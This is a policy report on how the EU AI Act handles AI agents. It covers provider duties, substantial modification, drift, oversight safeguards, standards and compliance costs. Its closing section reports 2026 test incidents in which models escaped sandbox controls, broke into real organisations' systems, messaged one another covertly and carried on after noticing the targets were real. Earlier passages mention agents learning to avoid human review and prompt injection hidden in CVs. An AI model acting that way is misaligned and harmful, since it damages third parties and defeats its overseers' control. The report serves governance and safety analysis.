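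The exemption's wording also causes a problem because, read literally, it removes all of Article 25(2), including the sentence that ends the first provider's role. The software company could then remain a provider alongside the employer, even though it had prohibited the change. The rest of the exemption mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation, so legislators probably meant to remove only those.

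Article 25(4) may give the employer another way to get help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Schnurr pointed out before the final amendment that this rule had no exemption for suppliers that prohibit high-risk uses, and the amended text still has none. Such a supplier might therefore owe help under Article 25(4) even when Article 25(2) exempts it from the same duty.

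The amendment also added AI models to the list of components in Article 25(4), so a model's developer clearly has to enter into such an agreement. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. A developer that lets anyone download its model may struggle to comply, because it doesn't know which companies are using the model to build high-risk systems.

### An office agent asked to filter applications

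The recruiter who asks the office agent for the ten best applicants has 400 CVs to read, and her employer already pays for the agent. To her, the request may seem no different from asking for a meeting summary. She has probably not read the software company's terms of use.

Her employer is the deployer because she uses the agent under its authority. The employer knows what the vacancy requires and can find out what happens to the 390 people not on the list, but it does not know how the agent compares applicants or whether anyone has tested the agent for bias. The employer's managers may not know about the request.

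The software company knows the agent's standing instructions, tools and test results. But it may have thousands of customers, and its contracts may prevent it from reading their requests. Schnurr notes that even a provider with few customers may know little about how they use a general-purpose system.

The model's developer knows how it trained and tested the model, but it has no direct relationship with the employer or the applicants. Its duties as the provider of a general-purpose model are the same whether the agent books rooms or ranks people. The applicants may see only a refusal, from which they cannot tell which company's mistake might have caused it.

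Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in knowledge between model providers, system providers and deployers. They also argue that duties to disclose information do not adequately solve the problem of "many hands", in which several organisations each control part of a system and none is responsible for the whole. The office agent shows one reason why: most disclosure goes from the developer towards the user, but in this case the most important information is the new use, which the user knows about first. Schnurr finds nothing in the Act that directly requires a company to tell the original provider when it modifies a system.

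### Who has the provider's duties

On one reading of Article 25, the employer becomes the provider because it directed the agent towards a high-risk use. The employer knows about that use, benefits from it and can stop it. Schnurr applies this reading to a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general chat system. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. On this reading, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a new purpose, even though it has made no technical changes to it.

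Schnurr considers it unclear whether personnel staff change a general assistant's purpose by asking it to summarise CVs or compare candidates, and warns that a low threshold for such a change could turn many deployers into providers.

The Act's definitions make the employer's position even less certain. Intended purpose depends on the provider's materials, which the recruiter has not changed. Her request might count only as misuse, which is not one of the three ways to become a provider. If the software company had also excluded recruitment, nobody would have the duties of a high-risk provider, even though the agent was ranking applicants.

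The other reading, which Bisconti and colleagues adopt, leaves the duties with the agent's original provider. The provider can test the agent and correct a fault for every customer at once, whereas a thousand employers would each have to repeat the same work with less information. But this reading would be unfair to a provider that had clearly prohibited using the agent for recruitment, since it would still have to prepare for that use and might not be able to see it.

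Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, the agent would count as high-risk from the day it went on sale if the software company advertised it for every office task without consistently excluding recruitment. In that case, the recruiter did not change the agent's purpose, so the software company has the provider's duties and the employer remains a deployer. If the company did consistently exclude recruitment, paragraph 12 does not determine whether the employer has changed the purpose.

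The best way to fill that gap would be to ask whether the employer decided on the new use. An employer that writes a shortlisting template, connects the agent to the applicant database or tells recruiters to use it for every vacancy has given the agent a new purpose. A single experiment that breaks company policy looks more like misuse, at least until a manager finds out and lets it continue. This test would spare most ordinary deployers while covering those that make the agent part of their hiring process.

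It would not help with the agent that rejected applicants while clearing a mailbox, because neither the manager nor the employer decided to use it for recruitment. Schnurr observes that Article 25 is poorly suited to purposes that emerge from an agent's own behaviour. There is a good case for holding the software company responsible, even if its terms excluded recruitment. The company designed the agent to choose its own steps and could have prevented it from answering job applications. The employer should share the responsibility if it removed such a restriction or ignored a warning.

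The Commission's draft on classification mentions separate guidelines on Article 25, and its list of planned publications, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, also includes guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission does not appear to have published either by early December 2026.

### When an updated system is still the same system

Under the Act, the initial conformity assessment is the baseline for deciding whether a modification is substantial. In effect, a high-risk system counts as the same system as long as it stays within what the provider assessed, even if much of its code is new. A small change that takes it outside those limits can make it a new system.

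This approach gives Deployment B a clear starting point, because its provider has to assess it as a recruitment agent. The office agent may not have a starting point, because its provider did not need a conformity assessment if the agent was outside the high-risk class when it went on sale. In that case, there is no assessed version to compare with the agent that now ranks applicants. Schnurr recommends that the Commission address this problem specifically for general-purpose and agentic systems.

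Small updates can also add up. Suppose Deployment B wrongly rejects 4% of qualified applicants when its provider first assesses it, and each of the next eight updates adds half a percentage point. Each increase is small, but together they double the error rate to 8%. The definition of a substantial modification refers to the initial assessment, so the provider should compare each version with the one first assessed, not the previous one. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks of whether many minor updates amount to a substantial modification, but notes that these would add to companies' costs.

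A system's behaviour can change because of an update to a different product. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of the scoring system recalibrates it on data from newer patients, as planned from the start. The update improves accuracy for elderly patients and is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may become less reliable although nobody has changed it. An agent that relies on several other companies' tools has the same weakness.

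Software companies often test an update by giving it to some users and comparing the results with the old version. If a company did this with Deployment B, some applicants would be evaluated with a version that nobody had assessed. The Act exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, it allows real-world tests under rules that require a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. Schnurr considers it unclear whether testing an update inside an existing service counts as research or as deployment of the modified system.

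Products that were on the market before the high-risk rules applied can be exempt from them, so it also matters whether a changed product still counts as the same one. In a recital to the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council explain that a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling units of the same "type and model" as long as the design does not change. This is easy to apply to a machine with a model number, but harder to apply to an online agent, which has no separate units in the ordinary sense and whose provider may change its model, instructions and tools several times a month. Regulators will need to decide which of those changes affect the design, or a provider could keep selling a very different agent under an old name.

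### Behavioural drift

Behavioural drift is a gradual, unintended change in what a system does. Deployment B might store notes on earlier vacancies and start to favour applicants who resemble the people its employer hired. Nannini and colleagues count accumulated memory and adjustment to feedback as forms of the "adaptiveness" that the Act's definition of an AI system allows for. The Act therefore permits drift in principle. But they conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

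A provider has to keep a high-risk system accurate and robust throughout its life, and it has to know whether a change has gone beyond the original assessment. It cannot know this unless it can trace how the agent's behaviour has changed. The agent might still meet the requirements by luck, but that would not help the provider much, because it has to demonstrate compliance.

The meaning of "untraceable" matters here because a provider can detect that an agent has changed without being able to explain every choice the model makes. For example, it could run Deployment B on the same set of old applications every month and compare the shortlists. If they differed, it could delete the stored notes and repeat the test to see whether the notes caused the difference. Drift that can be tested this way is traceable, even though the model remains hard to interpret.

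With some agents, the provider cannot recreate the conditions of an earlier run. The model's developer may have updated the model without notice, the agent may have rewritten its own notes, and the websites it uses may have changed. The argument for ruling out high-risk agents is persuasive for agents like these, but it does not apply to high-risk agents in general, and nobody has established how many products have this problem.

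Providers of recruitment agents still have time to make drift traceable before the high-risk rules apply. The most direct way is to limit drift by fixing the model version, restricting what the agent can remember and requiring approval for new tools. These limits would make some agents less useful, but that is a reasonable trade-off for a system that decides who gets an interview.

Stored notes are part of the AI system, but a change in a website is not obviously a change to the system. Drift caused by a website may therefore not count as a substantial modification, even if it affects applicants in the same way. The provider would still have to correct it, because the accuracy and robustness requirements continue to apply.

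### When to reclassify a system

Schnurr proposes that official guidance sort changes by where they occur: in the model, in the rest of the system, in its safeguards, or in the way an organisation supervises it. The following events cover all four, and add changes in marketing and in the people affected:

| Event | Question to answer | Who is likely to know first |
|---|---|---|
| A new or retrained model | Does the system still pass the tests in its original assessment? | The model provider |
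| A new tool, data source or permission | Can the system now perform or influence a listed use? | Whoever adds it |
| The removal of a filter or approval step | Can someone still stop a harmful action in time? | The deployer |
| Use on a new group of people | Did the provider test the system for people like them? | The deployer |
| A new template, advertisement or type of customer | Do the provider's materials now promote a listed use? | The system provider |
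| A complaint or accident | Did the system do something outside its stated purpose? | The deployer |
| A fixed date, such as every six months | How far has the system moved from the version originally assessed? | The system provider |

When one of these events occurs, the company that learns of it could take the following steps:

1. Describe the change, including who made it and when.
2. Check whether the system's actual use is now on the Act's list, and whether any exception still applies.
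3. If the system was already high-risk, check whether the provider planned for the change and whether it affects compliance or the intended purpose.
4. Decide who is the provider after the change, and tell the other companies involved.
5. Suspend the new use or restore the earlier version until that provider has completed any assessment it needs.

The fourth step often depends on contracts. The software company could require its customers to report any plan to use the office agent for a listed purpose. It could also ask the model's developer to give notice before changing a model, early enough for the company to repeat its tests.

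Each provider should keep the original assessment and a dated record of the model version, instructions, tools and permissions in use. It should also keep old advertisements and terms of use, because a dispute about intended purpose may depend on what customers read when they bought the product. If a company decides that a change is not substantial, it should write down why at the time, because an explanation produced only after a complaint will be less convincing.

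Some signs that actual use no longer matches the stated purpose are visible without reading customers' private requests. Employers may connect the office agent to applicant-tracking software, save templates with names like "shortlist", or ask the support desk why one candidate ranked above another. Sales staff may use CVs in demonstrations because customers respond well to them. A large number of licences in personnel departments is weaker evidence, since those departments also write letters and book rooms.

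If several of these signs appear, the software company should either block the use or assess the agent for use in recruitment. Adding another prohibition to the terms of service would do little to protect applicants, and it might not protect the company either if its own demonstrations still showed the agent sorting CVs.

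## Setting oversight to fit the deployment

Oversight of an AI system includes everything that helps people notice its mistakes, limit the damage and repair it. The EU AI Act will require human oversight, logs and appropriate accuracy for high-risk systems, but it leaves most of the detail to companies and standards bodies. Deployments A and B need different safeguards because a bad summary does harm when a reader believes it, whereas a recruitment agent can act before anyone reads its output.

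### Safeguards for a summariser

Readers should know that an AI system wrote the summary. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Anyone who opens Deployment A probably already knows that AI wrote the summary, but a colleague who receives it by email may not. A label that stays attached when someone copies the text helps, although it doesn't identify errors in the summary.

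Accuracy testing can find those errors, provided that the test documents resemble the ones the product will meet. A summariser that does well on news articles may misread scanned contracts or CVs with two columns. Testers can take a random sample of a customer's documents and count the summaries that contain a serious error. If they find none in n summaries, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. For 300 summaries:

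3 ÷ 300 = 1%

After a perfect test of that size, an employer that summarises 10,000 documents a year could still receive about 100 seriously wrong summaries.

Links from each statement in a CV summary to its source would help a recruiter notice where the model misread the CV, but they would not show what the summary left out, and a recruiter in a hurry may not click on them.

The GDPR applies whenever the documents contain personal data. If the provider deletes each document after summarising it, a leak will expose less, but the provider will have less evidence when someone complains. Deletion is usually the better choice for Deployment A, because the user still has the original.

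### Safeguards for an agent

Deployment B also reads documents, so it needs accuracy tests and data protection too. Its other safeguards limit or record what it does:

| Measure | Harm it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Deleted records, leaked files and actions outside the task | The employer grants broad access to save time |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Wrong refusals, payments and deletions | The reviewer approves without checking |
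| Activity logs | Mistakes that nobody can trace | Nobody reads the log, or it omits what the agent had read |
| Identification to third parties | People mistaking the agent for a person, or not knowing whom to hold responsible | Impostors copy the identifier, or the agent uses an employee's account |
| Spending and time limits | Endless loops and large bills | A single cheap, quick action does the damage |
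| A means of stopping it | Harm that continues after someone has noticed it | The stop comes too late or leaves work half done |
| Incident reporting | The same failure happening to other customers | The definition of an incident excludes the failure |

Permissions deserve the most attention because they work even when nobody is monitoring the system. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing them outside the model. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends giving agents only the access their task requires and, where possible, limiting their network connections to an approved list. It also tells companies to expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses frequently.

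*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes what can happen when oversight doesn't fit the deployment. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live computing environment, which led to a 13-hour outage in one region of the company's cloud service. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than the AI. Whichever was at fault, tighter permissions could have prevented the deletion, while a spending limit probably would not have helped.

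Logs help people work out what happened after an incident. Under the Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. A useful log of Deployment B would record each tool call, the text the agent had just read, the model version and the name of anyone who approved the action. It would also contain a lot of personal data about applicants, so the employer should restrict access and set a deletion date.

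Article 50 already requires the provider of Deployment B to ensure that applicants know they are corresponding with an AI system. Disclosure is harder when an agent deals with other software. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch, points out that EU consumer law assumes a human decides to buy. An agent that buys through a direct software connection bypasses the screen where a shop displays its warnings. Busch proposes building information duties and consent into the technical protocols agents use, with different rules for agents that need confirmation at every step and those that buy on their own.

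A company also has to decide what counts as an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. If Deployment B bypassed an approval step to finish sooner, that would be a control incident. If a hidden sentence in a CV made it forward other people's applications, the agencies would treat the event primarily as an ordinary cybersecurity problem, because the prompt injection would count as an instruction. They also recommend recording near-misses.

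A refusal based on a misread CV would normally count as neither kind of incident, because the employer had authorised the agent to send refusals. Yet this may be the most common harm from Deployment B. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A pattern of discriminatory refusals could qualify, but a single misread CV probably would not. The employer should therefore keep its own record of wrong decisions and share it with the provider.

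### How much a person can check

Suppose that Deployment B takes 200 actions an hour and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each one:

200 × 0.5 minutes = 100 minutes of review per hour

The employer would need almost two full-time reviewers for one agent. If only 5% of the actions are irreversible and the reviewer checks only those, the load is much smaller:

200 × 0.05 × 0.5 minutes = 5 minutes of review per hour

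The second figure is low because it is based on 30-second checks. In that time a reviewer can check the name and address on a refusal, but can't read the applicant's CV. If a proper check takes five minutes, the ten irreversible actions need 50 minutes of review per hour.

Reviewing only irreversible actions can also miss the original mistake. The "2 years" entry in the database never goes to a reviewer because someone can still correct it. The reviewer sees only the refusal based on that entry. The approval screen should therefore show the relevant part of the CV rather than the agent's record of it.

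The provider can reduce the oversight load by making more actions reversible. For example, the agent could hold refusals in an outbox for a day, or move files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them. The delay helps only if someone checks the outbox or applicants can report mistakes in time.

Employers already have a legal duty to involve a person in some decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The GDPR's preamble gives recruitment without human intervention as an example. Exceptions exist, such as explicit consent, but even then the person can generally ask for human intervention. European data protection authorities do not accept a token sign-off as human involvement. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated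 decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an applicant-ranking tool whose scores recruiters nearly always follow.

A person who approves hundreds of correct actions may stop looking for mistakes. Singapore's IMDA recommends requiring human approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly auditing whether human oversight still works. An employer could audit this by adding known mistakes to the reviewer's queue. A reviewer who catches only 6 of 20 planted mistakes is probably missing most of the real ones too.

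Nannini and colleagues identify a risk that reinforcement learning may also teach an agent to avoid review. If training rewards speed and each approval request causes a delay, the agent may come to prefer actions that need no approval. This is another reason for the scaffold, rather than the model, to decide which actions need a person's approval.

### How people supervise agents

The best evidence on supervision in ordinary use comes from software development. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic examined sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and nearly a million tool calls by agents its customers had built.

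By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary.

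That interpretation is plausible, but the interruption rate does not measure how carefully users were watching. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more help.

Among customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Supervision was therefore less common where the agent had more chances to go wrong. Overall, 73% of calls appeared to have some human involvement. That figure is probably too high, because Claude classified the data and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

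Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. It did so more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions are a useful safeguard when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but they won't catch errors it makes confidently, such as misreading a CV.

Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a reviewer would see fewer than two of Deployment B's 200 hourly actions. But almost half of the calls in the study came from software engineering, where people can often undo a change. Anthropic cites emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and a recruitment agent sends emails all day.

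Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, since this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the review-load calculation supports its conclusion. The study is weaker evidence against requiring approval for particular actions. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a recruiter can't test whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job.

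### Article 14 and the stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this treats stopping an agent as simpler than it is. Someone has to specify in advance which events will trigger an automatic shutdown, and an agent may meet situations that nobody foresaw. An agent that has already sent messages or made payments may have no safe state to return to. It may also act too quickly for a person to follow.

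If someone stops Deployment B after it has sent 40 of 80 mistaken refusals, that spares the other 40 applicants but does not help those already refused. Stopping the agent that cuts a retailer's cloud bill could even create a new problem if the agent is moving a database to a cheaper server at the time, because half the data could be left on each server.

A workable stop procedure would therefore withdraw the agent's passwords and access rights from outside, finish or reverse the current operation, cancel any operations still waiting, and give a person a list of what the agent had already done. The provider should test the procedure in the middle of a task, since a test on an idle agent would reveal very little.

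The criticism is right about the difficulty, but Article 14 may be demanding rather than naive. It requires a safe state, so a provider whose agent has none may have to create one, for example by delaying emails and keeping backups that the agent can't delete. The Act applies these requirements only "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers and authorities could still disagree about how much is enough.

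There is also a gap between designing oversight and carrying it out. Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. Deployers must assign competent people, follow the instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks arise. Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on deployers to set up complex measures that a provider specifies. An instruction to read each CV before approving a refusal should bind the employer, but a provider could avoid any dispute over this by having the software block approval until someone has opened the CV.

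### Article 15 and tasks without a correct answer

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects. Providers must state in the instructions the system's accuracy levels and the metrics they used to measure them.

Accuracy can only be measured when there is a correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so several different allocations might be defensible. Measuring consistency does not solve this problem, because in practice it usually means checking whether the accuracy score stays stable.

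They consider robustness a better fit for agents, but object that the Act focuses on technical faults, backup systems and biased feedback. An agent can do harm without a technical fault or biased feedback. For instance, pricing algorithms at German petrol stations learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense, although no component had failed.

Some recruitment tasks have a correct answer and others don't. A provider can measure how often Deployment B gets the number of years on a CV wrong, but there is no comparable error rate for whether the agent gave the last interview slot to the better of two strong candidates. The provider can still look for signs of bad judgement by changing only the name on a CV, or running the same applications twice, and checking whether the shortlist changes. These tests can reveal a problem with a ranking, though passing them doesn't prove that the ranking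 is right.

The Act's duty to manage risks throughout a system's life (Article 9) partly makes up for the limits of Article 15, because it can cover failures that appear only in use. The duty applies only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. A provider could fix a misleading approval screen under this duty, but could not foresee everything that applicants might send to the agent.

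### Guidance for agents in Singapore and the United States

Singapore has guidance specifically for companies that deploy agents. The government announced it on 22 January in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework has four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, adding technical controls and preparing users for their responsibilities. An update on 20 May added case studies and advice on agents from other companies, multi-agent systems and automation bias, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

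The framework does not depend on a list of sensitive uses, so it applies to the cloud-bill agent as much as to Deployment B. It also addresses the employer directly, whereas the EU puts most of the design duties on the provider. But the framework is voluntary, so a careless company can ignore it.

US work has concentrated on security and identity. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for evidence on securing agents (Federal Register, 2026). It then started a wider programme on agents' identity, security and ability to work together (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes related sessions for the finance, healthcare and education sectors.

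In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked how an organisation should identify its agents and what information an identifier needs. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In October, NIST published a follow-up blog post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government had no unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of its own AI agents, according to *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

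Work on agent identifiers will probably help the retailer with the cloud-bill agent more than the applicants in Deployment B. An identifier can show which agent deleted a backup and who had authorised it to act, but not whether an agent ranked applicants fairly.

### The EU's harmonised standards

The technical standards whose delay helped postpone the Act's high-risk rules are called harmonised standards. Providers don't have to follow them, but those that do get a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume they comply with the requirements the standards cover. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a published standard creates this presumption only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

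The first standard, on quality management, covers the procedures a provider uses to comply with the Act. According to CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it applies to every sector and is part of a larger set. It may help the provider of Deployment B organise its testing, but the detailed rules on logs, accuracy and oversight belong in other standards.

These standards are taking longer. CEN and CENELEC released a draft standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, for comment in May 2026. Its listed publication date is 30 May 2027, about six months before the rules for high-risk recruitment systems apply. According to Nannini and colleagues, the January 2026 draft also covered transparency and human oversight.

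To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote on delayed standards if the consultation, called the enquiry, has a positive result. They will deal with the comments in the next version. They may therefore publish the first version uncorrected even if an expert points out during the enquiry that the draft does not work for agents.

Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to specify how people can oversee agents, how to manage the data that agents collect continuously, and how to measure agents' accuracy on open-ended tasks. Until the standards do so, a provider has to justify its own methods to the authorities.

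### What developers disclose and whether to register agents

Buyers often have little information about how safe an agent is. Of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Only four had an agent-specific system card, a document describing the agent's abilities, risks and tests. The Index relied on public information and correspondence with developers, so some developers may have run tests without publishing them. But an employer choosing between two recruitment agents could not compare unpublished results. A safety report on the underlying model is a poor substitute because it may not cover the tools the agent uses.

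Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments cannot regulate AI systems they don't know about, and proposes registers for frontier models and autonomous agents. Governments already register companies, cars and medical devices. Under the scheme for models, developers would confidentially tell the government about a model's size, training data, tests and known risks. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt the model's use by suspending its registration.

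A register of agents could work similarly. An email service or bank might refuse to deal with an agent unless a company was listed in the register as responsible for it. This would make harm easier to trace, though dishonest operators could borrow another agent's identity or use a person's account.

Deciding what to register would be harder for agents than for cars. A company can start hundreds of copies of an agent in a few minutes and change their tools the same day. A register of every copy would be out of date almost immediately, and registering only products would not show which permissions each customer had granted. A sensible compromise would be to register the product and the responsible company, and require deployers to keep their own list of agents that can take irreversible actions affecting outsiders.

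### What compliance costs

In its 2021 impact assessment for the Act, the European Commission estimated that the requirements would cost a provider about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission estimated that human oversight would cost the organisation using the system €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

A provider that has no quality management system would pay much more at first. Renda and colleagues, in a supporting study for the Commission, estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it about €71,400 a year. A startup with one recruitment tool can't spread this over many products as a large company can. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) similarly argues that the costs of US security standards for agents would burden smaller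 firms more.

The official estimates predate today's agents, and the figure for human oversight may be too low for Deployment B. Suppose the agent runs for eight hours on 220 days a year, or 1,760 hours, and a reviewer costs €30 an hour:

| What the reviewer checks | Review time per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Every action, 30 seconds each | 2,933 hours | €88,000 |
| The irreversible 5%, 30 seconds each | 147 hours | €4,400 |
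| The irreversible 5%, five minutes each | 1,467 hours | €44,000 |

The Commission's range is close to the cost of quickly checking the agent's irreversible actions. Careful review would cost several times as much, although an employer that fills only a few posts a year would run the agent for far fewer hours.

### Duties for four deployments

The duties below apply to private companies in the EU. The applicant-ranking tool and the hiring agent are high-risk, while the general summariser and the cloud-bill agent are assumed not to be. "Law" means EU law already requires the measure, and "2027" means the AI Act will require it from 2 December 2027, except for some older products. "Advisable" measures are recommendations.

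Private employers generally don't have to assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before using it, a gap that Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise. The table lists this assessment as recommended for both recruitment products. Most of the measures for the cloud-bill agent are only advisable, but a retailer that gives it administrator rights should at least limit its permissions, protect backups and require approval before deletions.

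| Measure | Summariser (Deployment A) | Applicant-ranking tool | Hiring agent (Deployment B) | Cloud-bill agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Law, unless the use of AI is obvious | 2027: tell applicants about its role | Law: tell applicants they are dealing with AI; 2027: explain its role | Law if it deals directly with people, unless obvious |
| Data protection | Law for personal data | Law | Law | Law if it can reach personal data |
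| Accuracy tests | Advisable, on customers' own documents | 2027 | 2027; tests of whole tasks advisable | Advisable, in a copy of the retailer's systems |
| A way to check the source | Advisable: link statements to the document | Advisable: link scores to the CV | Advisable: show the CV beside each refusal | Advisable: show what each change will affect |
| Limited permissions | No tools to limit | No tools to limit | Law for access to personal data; otherwise advisable | Law for access to personal data; otherwise advisable |
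| Human review | Advisable: read the original before important decisions | Law if the score effectively decides, with exceptions; 2027: human oversight | Law for refusals, with exceptions; 2027: human oversight | Advisable before deletions and account changes |
| Activity logs | Advisable only without the documents' contents | 2027 | 2027 | Advisable |
| Identification to other software | Not needed | Not needed | Advisable | Advisable |
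| Spending and time limits | Not needed | Not needed | Advisable | Advisable |
| A means of stopping it | Not needed | 2027 | 2027; tests during a task advisable | Advisable, with backups the agent cannot delete |
| Incident reporting | Law for serious data breaches | Law for serious data breaches; 2027 for other serious incidents | Law for serious data breaches; 2027 for other serious incidents; near-misses advisable | Law for serious data breaches; otherwise advisable |
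| Fundamental-rights assessment | Not needed | Advisable | Advisable | Not needed |

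## Covering harms that no category of use catches

Some harms occur when there is no deployer to restrict an agent's permissions or check its refusals. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems during tests. No customer had given the models a job, so there was no intended purpose to compare with the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Use-based rules are also hard to apply to models that a developer keeps for its own use, deliberate misuse, models that anyone can download, and harm that builds up across many deployments. The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models cover part of this gap.

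### The 2026 testing incidents

Developers test how well their models can hack so that they know which safeguards a model needs before release. They give the model a target inside a sealed environment and often switch off some of the usual safeguards to see what it can do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest incident. In July, the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models. The model most responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents working on separate tasks found an unauthorised way to leave messages for one another and began to share discoveries and divide up the work.

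The agents were mostly looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but still prioritized finding a solution.

One OpenAI team had already seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It then quarantined the research model, delayed large training runs and tightened isolation and monitoring.

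The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Claude Opus 4.7 reached several hundred rows of one company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. A third, unreleased model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the unauthorised access.

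Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A developer would probably miss a problem that rare in a few hundred test runs, but should expect to see it several times in hundreds of thousands.

Google followed on 18 September. According to Soares, the company said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies after guessing credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test.

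Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which is a fault in what the model was trying to do. That fits the model that stopped, but it fits Claude Opus 4.7 less well, because in all four of its runs Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and carried on. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, finds both kinds of failure in OpenAI's case. The panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic security practices, but it is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

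### Why a list of uses would not have helped

These tests were meant to measure hacking ability, which is not a use listed in Annex III. Adding it would not have solved the problem, because the harm came from what the agents did outside their assigned tasks.

The incidents also show that a model can pose more risk before release than after it. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. If so, the model was more dangerous in the developer's tests than it would have been in a customer's product.

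Rules on conduct fit these cases better, since breaking into a computer is illegal whatever the intruder's purpose. But a prosecution would come only after the break-in, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that applying the main US hacking law to these cases would raise difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility.

### Models that stay inside the company

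Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. A developer might use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, regards autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential of these uses. Annex III does not cover this use, even though a flaw that one model introduces into the next could reach every product built on the newer model.

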